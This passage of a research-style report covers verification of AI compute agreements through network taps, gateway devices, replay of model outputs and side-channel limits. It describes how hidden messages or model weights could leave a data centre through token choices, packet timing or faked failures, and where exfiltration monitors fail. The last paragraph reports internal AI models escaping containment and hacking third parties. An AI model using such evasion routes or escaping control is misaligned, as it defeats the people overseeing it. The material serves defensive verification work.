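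Faster inference also narrows the gap, because it needs more bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart's token figure comes from a system that processed about 310 prompt tokens per second per GPU, and they warn that this is a major source of error. DeepSeek's servers process about 30 times as many. With the mix of servers in Cankaya's example, a pod of 128 chips would take in 3.8 megabits of prompts per second, nearly four times the suggested cap. The cap would have to rise to about 4 megabits per second unless the operator compressed the text, which Scher and Thiergart expect to work well. At 4 megabits per second, training under their assumptions would be about 26 times slower instead of 105, and the 67-day run would take just under five years. Images, audio and video would need even more bandwidth, so pods that handle them might need separate rules.

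The pods could also use pipeline parallelism, dividing one model's layers among themselves and exchanging activations. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a model with 5,000 activations per token could process only 12.5 tokens per second under the 1-megabit cap. Even with 100-fold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training run. This margin may shrink as models grow. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) points out that pipeline training needs less communication relative to computation in larger models. Doubling the activations per token doubles the traffic but roughly quadruples the arithmetic in each layer.

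Loading the Llama 3 model into a pod at 1 megabit per second would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow full speed occasionally, for instance once every 48 hours. The inspector would have to make sure that the pods use these periods only to load approved data. Slow loading would also hinder reinforcement learning if the chips that train and the chips that generate text were in different pods, because each delivery of new weights would take 75 days. If the training changed only a small set of added weights, equal to 1% of the model's size, each delivery would take 18 hours. A system that fits into one pod wouldn't have this delay.

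Scher and Thiergart consider the cap highly feasible and expect it to take less than two years to develop. They think the cables and switches would be straightforward to check. They worry more about hidden connections, because a radio link as fast as a 5G phone's could be enough for distributed training, and they suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. They also expect the limits to need regular revision, but think it unlikely that better training methods will eliminate the difference between how much data is sent for gradients and for tokens.

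They see a greater threat in developers shifting computation toward generating training data. A model that generates training data for its successor sends out only text, so the cap wouldn't slow it down. If generating the data took most of the computation behind a new model, the cap would affect only the small part that changes the weights.

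## Watching the links between the data centre and the outside world

A rack whose chips communicate over copper can do a lot of work that no optical tap would record. But its operators still have to send it instructions and collect the results. If a few cables are the building's only connection to the outside world, both must cross them. An inspector who records all the traffic on those cables can limit what hidden work achieves without seeing the work.

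### Instructions in, results out

Cankaya argues that perfect taps on the external links would make all other taps unnecessary. An operator with a hidden job would have to get the instructions in, run the job without leaving traces at any other tap, and get the results out. If the job used an undeclared model, the operator would also have to get that model to the chips. To detect the job, the inspector would need to notice only one of these steps on one occasion.

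The inspector checks that everything leaving the data centre follows from what came in and from the declared state of the cluster. If a prompt went in and the declaration names the model that processed it, the trusted cluster can replay the request and compute the expected output. It can do the same for simpler traffic, such as the reply to an administrator's command.

Some outgoing data can't be explained this way. Nobody can recompute a chip's exact temperature or a time stamp accurate to the nanosecond, so the last digits could carry hidden information. Cankaya would limit this through rules, such as requiring fixed formats and summaries instead of detailed readings. It is still unclear how much of a real data centre's outgoing traffic an inspector could explain. Cankaya puts this question to network engineers in the system overview, because much of the traffic has nothing to do with training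 or inference.

External links are much easier to monitor than the links between chips. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 chips serving text sends less than 1 gigabit per second to the outside world, while its links to other units can carry about 205,000 gigabits per second. For 200,000 chips, the external total would be about 600 gigabits per second, so inspectors could record all of it instead of taking samples. They could also delay the traffic slightly, since a model already takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to generate each token. The same delay between chips would make many jobs impractical.

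The external links also carry more useful content because they carry the text itself, whereas activations mean little unless the inspector knows which text produced them. The text helps inspectors check compliance with rules about what people use a model for. Requests also take relatively little computation to replay. Cankaya estimates that replaying 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. One chip running as fast as those in Meta's Llama 3 training run could do this in under three hours.

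### One packet through the Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues propose recording this traffic with a Secure Gateway Device. When a user sends a prompt to a chatbot, for example, the prompt arrives at the data centre in encrypted packets, which a gateway decrypts. The Secure Gateway Device sits directly behind this gateway, so it receives readable data.

Each packet contains a piece of the prompt and several headers. Some header fields, such as the port number a computer uses to tell its connections apart, can hold almost any value, so a sender could hide a message in them. For connections that the data centre opens itself, the port number alone could carry about 15 bits. The device overwrites all such fields, setting unused padding to zero and replacing most other values with random numbers. It keeps a table of the old and new values, using about 200 bytes per connection, so that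 replies still reach the right place.

Fixed values would be easier to check, but outside attackers could predict them and take over connections. With random values, whoever picks them could use them to send a message. The operator and the inspector therefore generate them together:

1. Each side's equipment picks a random number and commits to it without revealing it.
2. Both sides reveal their numbers.
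3. The device compares the two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. For example, 0110 and 1011 give 1101.

If either side picks its number at random, the result is random too. Neither side can control the result, because neither can change its number after seeing the other's. The two sides prepare long lists of these values in advance and use them in a fixed order, so packets aren't delayed. Both sides can use optical splitters to read the rewritten packets and check that the device used the right values.

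Next, the device removes messages hidden in the timing by holding packets briefly and sending them on at a fixed rate. The operator could still hide information in the order of the packets, because it controls all the outgoing connections. At 100 gigabits per second, about 625,000 small packets fit into 10 milliseconds, and they can be arranged in an enormous number of ways. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore also fix the order of the connections and the number of packets each one sends in every interval. The operator could then still signal by opening and closing connections, but this would carry far less information.

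The device also hashes the contents of a group of packets, without the headers, and sends the hash to the inspector. A splitter gives the operator a copy. The prompt then continues to the chips, and the answer takes the same route in reverse.

The inspector's log doesn't show where one request ends and the next begins. In the system overview, Cankaya suggests that the operator supply a manifest listing which hashes belong to each prompt or answer. The inspector doesn't have to trust the manifest, because the trusted cluster can check it against the original data.

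Storing the original data is a large but manageable task. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips producing 200 million tokens per second would need about 1,260 petabytes of storage per year, five times the capacity of the storage system behind Meta's Llama 3 cluster. Nearly all of this is the standard text wrapped around each token, and the operator could reconstruct that text later. The answers alone would take up about 25 petabytes.

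### What could still get out

Most of the remaining risk comes from the answers themselves. A replay on AI chips often gives slightly different numbers, so the inspector has to accept some tokens that differ from those in the replay. An operator could choose among the acceptable tokens in a way that encodes a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could carry about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens per second, the total would be

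**200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second**

At that rate, the 810 gigabytes of weights in the largest Llama 3 model could leave the building in about two days. This is a worst case in which every chip runs inference at full speed and the operator manipulates every answer.

The figure of 0.1 bits comes from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). For a model with 30 billion weights, they found that replay reduced the hidden capacity to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. Each of that model's tokens can carry about 17 bits, and 0.5% of 17 is a little under 0.1. However, they studied a company protecting itself against a hacked server, and assumed that the company's logs and checking computer were trustworthy. Under an international agreement, the operator is the suspect and the models may be much larger, so the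 estimate of 40 megabits is only a rough guide.

Whether that is too much depends on how much capacity a hidden job would need. Cankaya considers an operator that secretly sends out 0.1% of the text a cluster could generate. At 16 bits per token, 0.1 bits of hidden capacity per visible token would be enough to send out about 0.6%, six times as much. Cankaya also gives a far lower estimate of hidden capacity, about 100 bits per second across all hidden channels in a cluster of 100,000 chips with strict rules on outgoing data. That figure seems plausible only if exact replay leaves almost no freedom in the choice of tokens.

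The operator could also fake hardware failures and send information by choosing where an answer breaks off. Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted unexpectedly about once every 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 200,000 chips would have 96 failures a day. With answers of up to 8,000 tokens, each failure could convey about 13 bits, or about 1 kilobit per day across all failures. The inspector could check the log for an unusually high failure rate.

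### Closing the largest gap

If a replay reproduced every answer exactly, the inspector wouldn't have to tolerate any differences. Cankaya and colleagues therefore propose requiring operators to record the details that affect rounding. Cankaya's experiments with exact replay support the proposal, although the program that imitates NVIDIA chips on ordinary processors doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models.

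Other tests show that repeating a run doesn't always reproduce its output exactly. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated runs of a fixed model on the same input produced different tokens. Exact replay may also be possible for training, since *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports exact replays of 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

Until exact replay is common, inspectors could combine weak evidence from many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested this on four models with 3 to 32 billion weights. An alarm for every difference from the replay would be useless, because even in honest runs 0.4% to 1.75% of tokens differed and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one difference, depending on the model.

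Their monitor instead keeps a running score. The score rises when an answer contains more suspicious differences than honest answers usually do, and falls otherwise. A difference is more suspicious when the replay clearly favoured another token. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that the monitor has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. This guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay the same as during calibration.

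When the sender didn't know the random seed used to pick tokens, the monitor typically raised an alarm within 6 to 14 answers. A sender who knew the seed could limit the changes to near-ties between tokens, where honest runs also differ. On the two mixture-of-experts models, the monitor then caught almost none of the hidden messages within 250 answers, although some carried a few hundredths of a bit per token. An operator under inspection would normally know its own seeds, so this harder case is the relevant one. A longer test might catch more, but only if the hidden messages produce more suspicious differences than honest runs do.

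Cankaya and colleagues also suggest letting the gateway choose each token. The chips would send it the scores for about 50 likely tokens, and the gateway would add just enough noise to hide the small rounding differences before choosing. The extra trip would take microseconds. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would work without making the answers worse.

### Closing every other path

The Secure Gateway Device would be of little use if data could leave by another route. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers leaks through radio waves, sound, power cables, cooling water and people carrying devices. It proposes metal enclosures around groups of racks, filters, deliberate noise, sensors and unannounced inspections.

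The aim is to limit hidden transmissions to a few kilobits per second, because stopping them completely would be much harder. A standard formula gives the highest possible data rate for a signal:

**maximum bits per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)**

Bandwidth here means the width of the signal's frequency range, in hertz. To limit a signal with a bandwidth of one billion hertz to 1 kilobit per second, the inspector would have to make it about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. MIRI considers this kind of suppression feasible in a guarded building, but it based that conclusion on three weeks of desk research, without a prototype.

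At a few kilobits per second, stealing a model would be very slow, but someone could still send a lot of text. The table compares the estimates, assuming 16 bits per token and continuous use.

| Remaining path | Estimated capacity | Time to send Llama 3's weights | Text per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens in answers | 40 Mbit/s | 2 days | 200 billion tokens |
| Paths around the gateway, at 5 kbit/s | 5 kbit/s | 41 years | 27 million tokens |
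| Faked failures | About 1 kbit/day | Over 10 million years | Fewer than 100 tokens |

An operator that wanted a hidden model's answers, not its weights, could therefore send out many answers from a building that met MIRI's target. But the target is an upper limit on what physics would allow, and a real transmitter would send less data and might be discovered.

Traffic entering the building is even harder to limit. The gateway records it and cleans up the headers, but people can put whatever they like in a prompt or an uploaded file. An inspector can't tell whether an ordinary-looking photo also contains instructions for a hidden job. Cankaya and colleagues mention rewriting prompts and files without changing their meaning, but this could make the service worse, and they leave it for future work.

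The device doesn't exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues point to earlier devices that rewrote headers at 100 gigabits per second, but those had to satisfy only one owner. Nobody has tested the complete design with two parties that distrust each other.

### What storage taps add

The record of external traffic shows which requests came in, but not which models were available inside the data centre to process them. An undeclared model might already have been on the operator's disks when monitoring began. To run it, the chips would have to load it over the storage network, where a tap could hash the weights as they passed.

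The inspector could then compare these hashes with those of the declared models. This works if the software divides the files the same way each time, or if the operator can later supply the original data for the trusted cluster to identify. A large load that matches no declared model would need an explanation. The same check works for datasets.

Together, the two records make it harder to hide work than either does alone. If the storage taps show that the chips loaded only one declared model, the inspector knows which model to use when replaying the answers. An operator could still give that model extra, undeclared work. Unrestricted incoming traffic is another weakness, because a model could arrive in pieces over the external links. That would be slow if users sent only text. A unit of 256 chips takes in about 14 megabits of prompts per second, so the Llama 3 weights would take more than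 five days to arrive even if they used all of that traffic. If users also uploaded images and video, the weights could arrive faster.

### Why taps between chips still matter

Cankaya and colleagues treat taps between chips as an additional layer of defence. These taps are harder to install than external ones, and they capture less of the work as more chips fit into one copper-linked system. But they can capture evidence of the computation itself, whereas external taps can detect a hidden job only when its instructions or results cross the data centre's boundary.

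The difference matters most for training. An operator breaks a ban on training as soon as it starts the run, but the new model could stay in the building for months without producing any unusual external traffic. If the operator used it to answer outside requests, the answers would probably not match those the inspector got by replaying the requests on the declared model. The operator could instead use it for research inside the building, or keep it until the agreement ended and then take it out. Taps between chips could reveal the run much earlier if copies of the model exchanged gradients over optical links. If the whole run fitted into one copper-linked system, the inspector would have to rely on storage taps and on accounting for the chips' time.

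Very small results are even harder to block. A hidden job might run for weeks to answer a single yes-or-no question, and even the faked failures could carry that answer out. Cankaya and colleagues accept that they can't block every bit, and say more work is needed on which hidden jobs would be harmful despite producing so little output.

Baker and colleagues' framework covers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, and it leaves out most small violations. They acknowledge that a leading model might be dangerous even when it runs on a smaller scale. Of their six layers, they think only network taps and security features inside the chips might also verify rules on small-scale use, because in principle these two can show all the code and data that the chips exchange. The external links alone can't show that much, so verifying such rules would require taps much closer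 to the chips.

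## Cost, component supply and the state of prototypes

Taps generally cost more the closer they are to the chips. Cankaya estimates that parts for taps on the external links would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. Parts for taps on the storage network would cost about 0.3% to 0.5%, and those for taps on the optical links between chips about 0.2% to 1.5%, depending on the level of the network. Cankaya's target is a cost below 5%, and ideally below 1%, so the price of parts probably won't decide whether states install taps. The supply of some components and the lack of tested equipment look like bigger obstacles.

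### What the parts cost

The estimate for the external links is the easiest to reproduce. For a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, Cankaya expects about 600 gigabits per second of prompts and answers. Other traffic could add a lot, so the estimate allows for 100 times as much, or 60 terabits per second. That would take about 300 transceivers and 150 FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), the programmable chips that hash the data:

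**150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000**

xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of this size, cost about $9.3 billion, so the parts come to just under 0.01% of the total.

Colossus 1 cost about $12 million for each unit of 256 GPUs. The table shows what the parts for one unit would cost at Cankaya's prices.

| Placement | Main parts | Cost per unit | Share of $12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| External links, with 100 times the expected traffic | FPGAs and transceivers, shared by the whole site | about $1,100 | 0.01% |
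| Storage network | 3 to 6 FPGAs, 64 receivers | $35,000–60,000 | 0.3–0.5% |
| Links between pods | 1 optical selector, 1 FPGA, splitters | about $25,000 | 0.2% |
| Links within a pod, if they use multimode fibre | The same, plus 512 new transceivers | about $175,000 | 1.5% |

Cankaya gives two cost figures for the storage network, 0.3–0.5% in the main text and 0.6–0.75% in an appendix. The parts listed in the appendix add up to the lower figure. Adding about $40,000 for new transceivers brings the total to the higher figure, but a data centre needs these only if its storage network has no single-mode link to tap.

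The estimate for links between pods is less certain. Cankaya extrapolated the selector's price of $10,000 to $15,000 from a model a quarter of the size. The estimate also counts one fibre per link, although a DR4 link has eight. If each unit needed eight selectors, the parts would cost roughly $90,000 to $130,000, or about 1%. For links within a pod, most of the cost comes from replacing transceivers. An operator who specified suitable transceivers when ordering the cluster would pay about 0.1% extra.

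All these figures cover only materials. Cankaya leaves out the physical security needed to stop an operator from running a cable around the taps, which could include guards, cameras and shielded enclosures. The parts lists also leave out the trusted cluster needed to replay the samples. Replaying 3,200 gradient samples from the Llama 3 run could take up to 17% of that run's computation, so checking the samples could cost much more than capturing them.

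### The cost of less reliable links

Splitters could also make a cluster less reliable by taking light from its weakest links. Meta, whose measurements Cankaya cites, proposes judging optical links by how often they interrupt work each year, because counting only replaced parts would miss brief dropouts.

Nobody seems to have published how many interruptions a splitter adds, but even a very low rate would matter. If each tapped link failed one extra time per century, a cluster with 16,000 links would have 160 extra interruptions a year, or about one every two days. Meta's Llama 3 run, on about as many GPUs, had roughly eight unexpected interruptions a day, so taps at that rate would have added about 6%. A cluster with ten times as many links would have ten times as many extra interruptions, and each could stall more chips.

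An active tap on the external links can't weaken a training signal, but if it fails, it cuts off the users. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 GPUs could earn $100,000 a day from inference. Six hours offline would cost as much as all the parts for tapping that unit's links to other pods. Spare hardware in the tap would reduce this risk cheaply, because the external links need so little equipment.

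### Which components are scarce

Cankaya also estimates what a worldwide rollout would need. The estimate starts from a stock of AI chips with the computing power of about 15 million H100s, which the research group Epoch AI expected to grow to about 100 million by 2027. Cankaya's component totals fit the larger figure, although Cankaya describes them as based on the smaller one. The table gives both figures and combines storage taps with taps at one level of the network between chips.

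| Component | Per unit of 256 chips | For 15 million H100s | For 100 million H100s | Production or demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical selectors | 1 | 59,000 | 390,000 | About 10,000 optical circuit switches made in 2023; over 50,000 a year forecast by 2029 |
| Single-mode transceivers, if all need replacing | 640 | 38 million | 250 million | About 71 million 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit units forecast for 2026 |
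| FPGAs | 4–7 | 230,000–410,000 | 1.6–2.7 million | Probably low millions a year |
| Splitters | 320 | 19 million | 125 million | About 200 million for China Mobile alone in 2025–27 |

Optical circuit switches, which would serve as the selectors, are the scarcest component. Even the smaller rollout would use more of them than are forecast to be made in 2029. Cankaya thinks manufacturers could make many more if there were buyers, and notes that one market forecast for 2029 rose by about 40% during 2025. Engineers might also find a simpler way to pick one fibre out of many, since the selector needs only a fraction of what a full optical switch can do.

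The smaller rollout would need about half as many transceivers as the industry expected to make in 2026. This is an upper limit, because many links already use single-mode fibre. The figures for 100 million H100s are probably too high for all the components, since newer chips have more computing power per link. But AI companies want the same transceivers for new data centres, and Cankaya says suppliers already struggle to meet demand. IEEE ComSoc's *AOI’s Multi-Year Tier-1 Hyperscaler Deal with Forecasted Demand Exceeding Committed Volumes* reports, for example, that a large cloud company expects to need more than the optics maker AOI has committed to supply.

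Cankaya therefore proposes installing taps in stages:

1. **External links** come first. Data centres with 15 million H100s would need only about 11,000 FPGAs and 23,000 transceivers, even with 100 times the expected traffic.
2. **The storage network** follows within months if the need is urgent, or otherwise within about a year.
3. **Links between chips** take several years, or less in an emergency, while manufacturers increase production of selectors and transceivers.

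In the first stage, an inspector could check what enters and leaves a data centre but couldn't directly observe a training run inside it. States that wanted to ban large training runs immediately would have to rely on other methods until the later stages were ready.

### What engineers have built

*Network Traffic Hashing*, by the British hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes the most detailed public test of tap equipment for AI verification. The firm's engineers tried to hash all the traffic on a 400-gigabit link as it arrived. One server generated artificial traffic, and another, with a 32-core processor, received and hashed it. The test did not cover the optical tap or use traffic from AI chips.

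Two families of hash function kept up with the link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger. None kept up with the smallest packets, which are 64 bytes, because a full link can carry 595 million of them per second. AI data centres mostly send large packets, so this limit may rarely matter in normal operation.

The engineers also tried an NVIDIA network card with its own processor and encryption hardware, which would have been cheaper and smaller than a server. It reached only 162 gigabits per second because the data had to pass through the card's memory twice. The design therefore still needs one bulky server per link, which Amodo Design considers unlikely to be acceptable where inspectors have to hash more than 10,000 links. Amodo expects some verification plans to need FPGAs or custom chips, but had not yet built an FPGA version.

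The two fastest functions in the test, AES-GMAC and SipHash, also have a security problem. Both use a secret key, and neither was designed to resist someone who knows it. An operator with the key might be able to produce false data that matched a recorded hash. But if the operator doesn't have the key, it can't recompute the hashes to check that the inspector's tap is leaking nothing, and that check is the main way to avoid having to trust the tap's chips. BLAKE3, a cryptographic hash function that needs no secret key, would avoid both problems, but in the test it kept up only when packets were 9,000 bytes.

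Another difficulty is the size of the log. With 1,500-byte packets and a 16-byte hash for each, one busy link would produce about 45 terabytes of hashes a day. Using 8-byte hashes would only halve the log, and with the smallest packets, two different packets would typically share a hash by chance within about nine seconds. Combining 100 packets into each hash would reduce the log to under half a terabyte a day.

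Two larger projects were under way in the summer of 2026. One was a pilot that Amodo Design was building with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs, according to the firm's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot would replay work and compare the results using DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' method for telling rounding differences from cheating. DiFR checks inference outputs, so even a successful pilot wouldn't show that inspectors can check the gradients that chips exchange in training.

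The other project is a test site run by Lucid Computing, a startup that has fitted measuring equipment to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods there, controls the test plan, and publishes the results, including failures. Most research on taps lacks this kind of evidence because few tests include an opponent who adapts.

Nobody seems to have published a test that captured traffic between AI chips with an independent tap and checked it against a declaration. The closest large-scale result comes from Jiang and colleagues, who reconstructed training jobs on 2,880 GPUs from the operator's own switch records. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, an appeal for engineers to join the field, describes technical demonstrations as in their "infant stages" and short of talent and funding. The overall design is also unfinished, and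 Cankaya labels the system overview a working draft.

### Taps at stock exchanges

Financial exchanges already use similar equipment. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, says it uses dozens of FPGA-based devices to copy and time-stamp traffic from traders' computers in its data centre. Traders may have reasons to hide what they did, and regulators need complete records that hold up in legal disputes. Such commercial devices handle links of 10 to 400 gigabits per second, and Cankaya puts the price of suitable hardware below $10,000 per unit.

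Cankaya concludes that parties who distrust each other already rely on network taps. Their use at financial exchanges is good evidence that the hardware can record fast links without losing data, but weaker evidence that both sides could trust the taps in an AI data centre. An exchange owns the network, controls the building and can read the traders' messages, whereas in an AI data centre the suspected party controls the building and the inspector isn't allowed to read the traffic. Exchanges also don't usually have to worry that a rival state has sabotaged the taps.

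Government networks offer a closer precedent for protection against sabotage. Infodas, a German company, makes an FPGA-based network card that is approved for NATO SECRET information. Technicians load its circuit design in a secure facility after the chip leaves the factory. But the card has to satisfy only the side that uses it, not both an inspector and the operator of the inspected cluster.

The scale is different too. Dozens of devices are enough for an exchange, while a single unit of 256 GPUs has about 256 links to other units. A data centre the size of Colossus 1 would have about 200,000 such links.

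### Who is asking for this monitoring

No international agreement or national law seems to require network taps in AI data centres yet, but interest in verification has grown. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. According to Fortune (2026), their letter called for international coordination to build them. Experts told the magazine that no company could credibly slow down alone, because less cautious rivals would gain ground.

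That request leaves open whether to use taps. Amodo Design says it still needs companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, such as that a cluster runs only inference or that it runs a particular approved model. Their choice affects what engineers should build, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

Some advocates of a slowdown think simpler methods would be enough. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that digital records and inspectors working alongside staff could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. This seems plausible where a government inspects companies under its own laws, but less so if the government itself is cheating, because it can instruct the staff and falsify the records.

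In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Daley warns that better monitoring can make such an agreement harder to reach, because the access that reassures one side may expose the other's secrets. The same problem arose in the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without inspections.

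The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to use their September 2026 meeting to gain time for work on AI safety. It argued that efforts to control AI lack time rather than semiconductors, energy or capital. It cited internal AI models that had escaped containment and hacked third parties, and warned that models could soon exceed people's ability to understand and control them.
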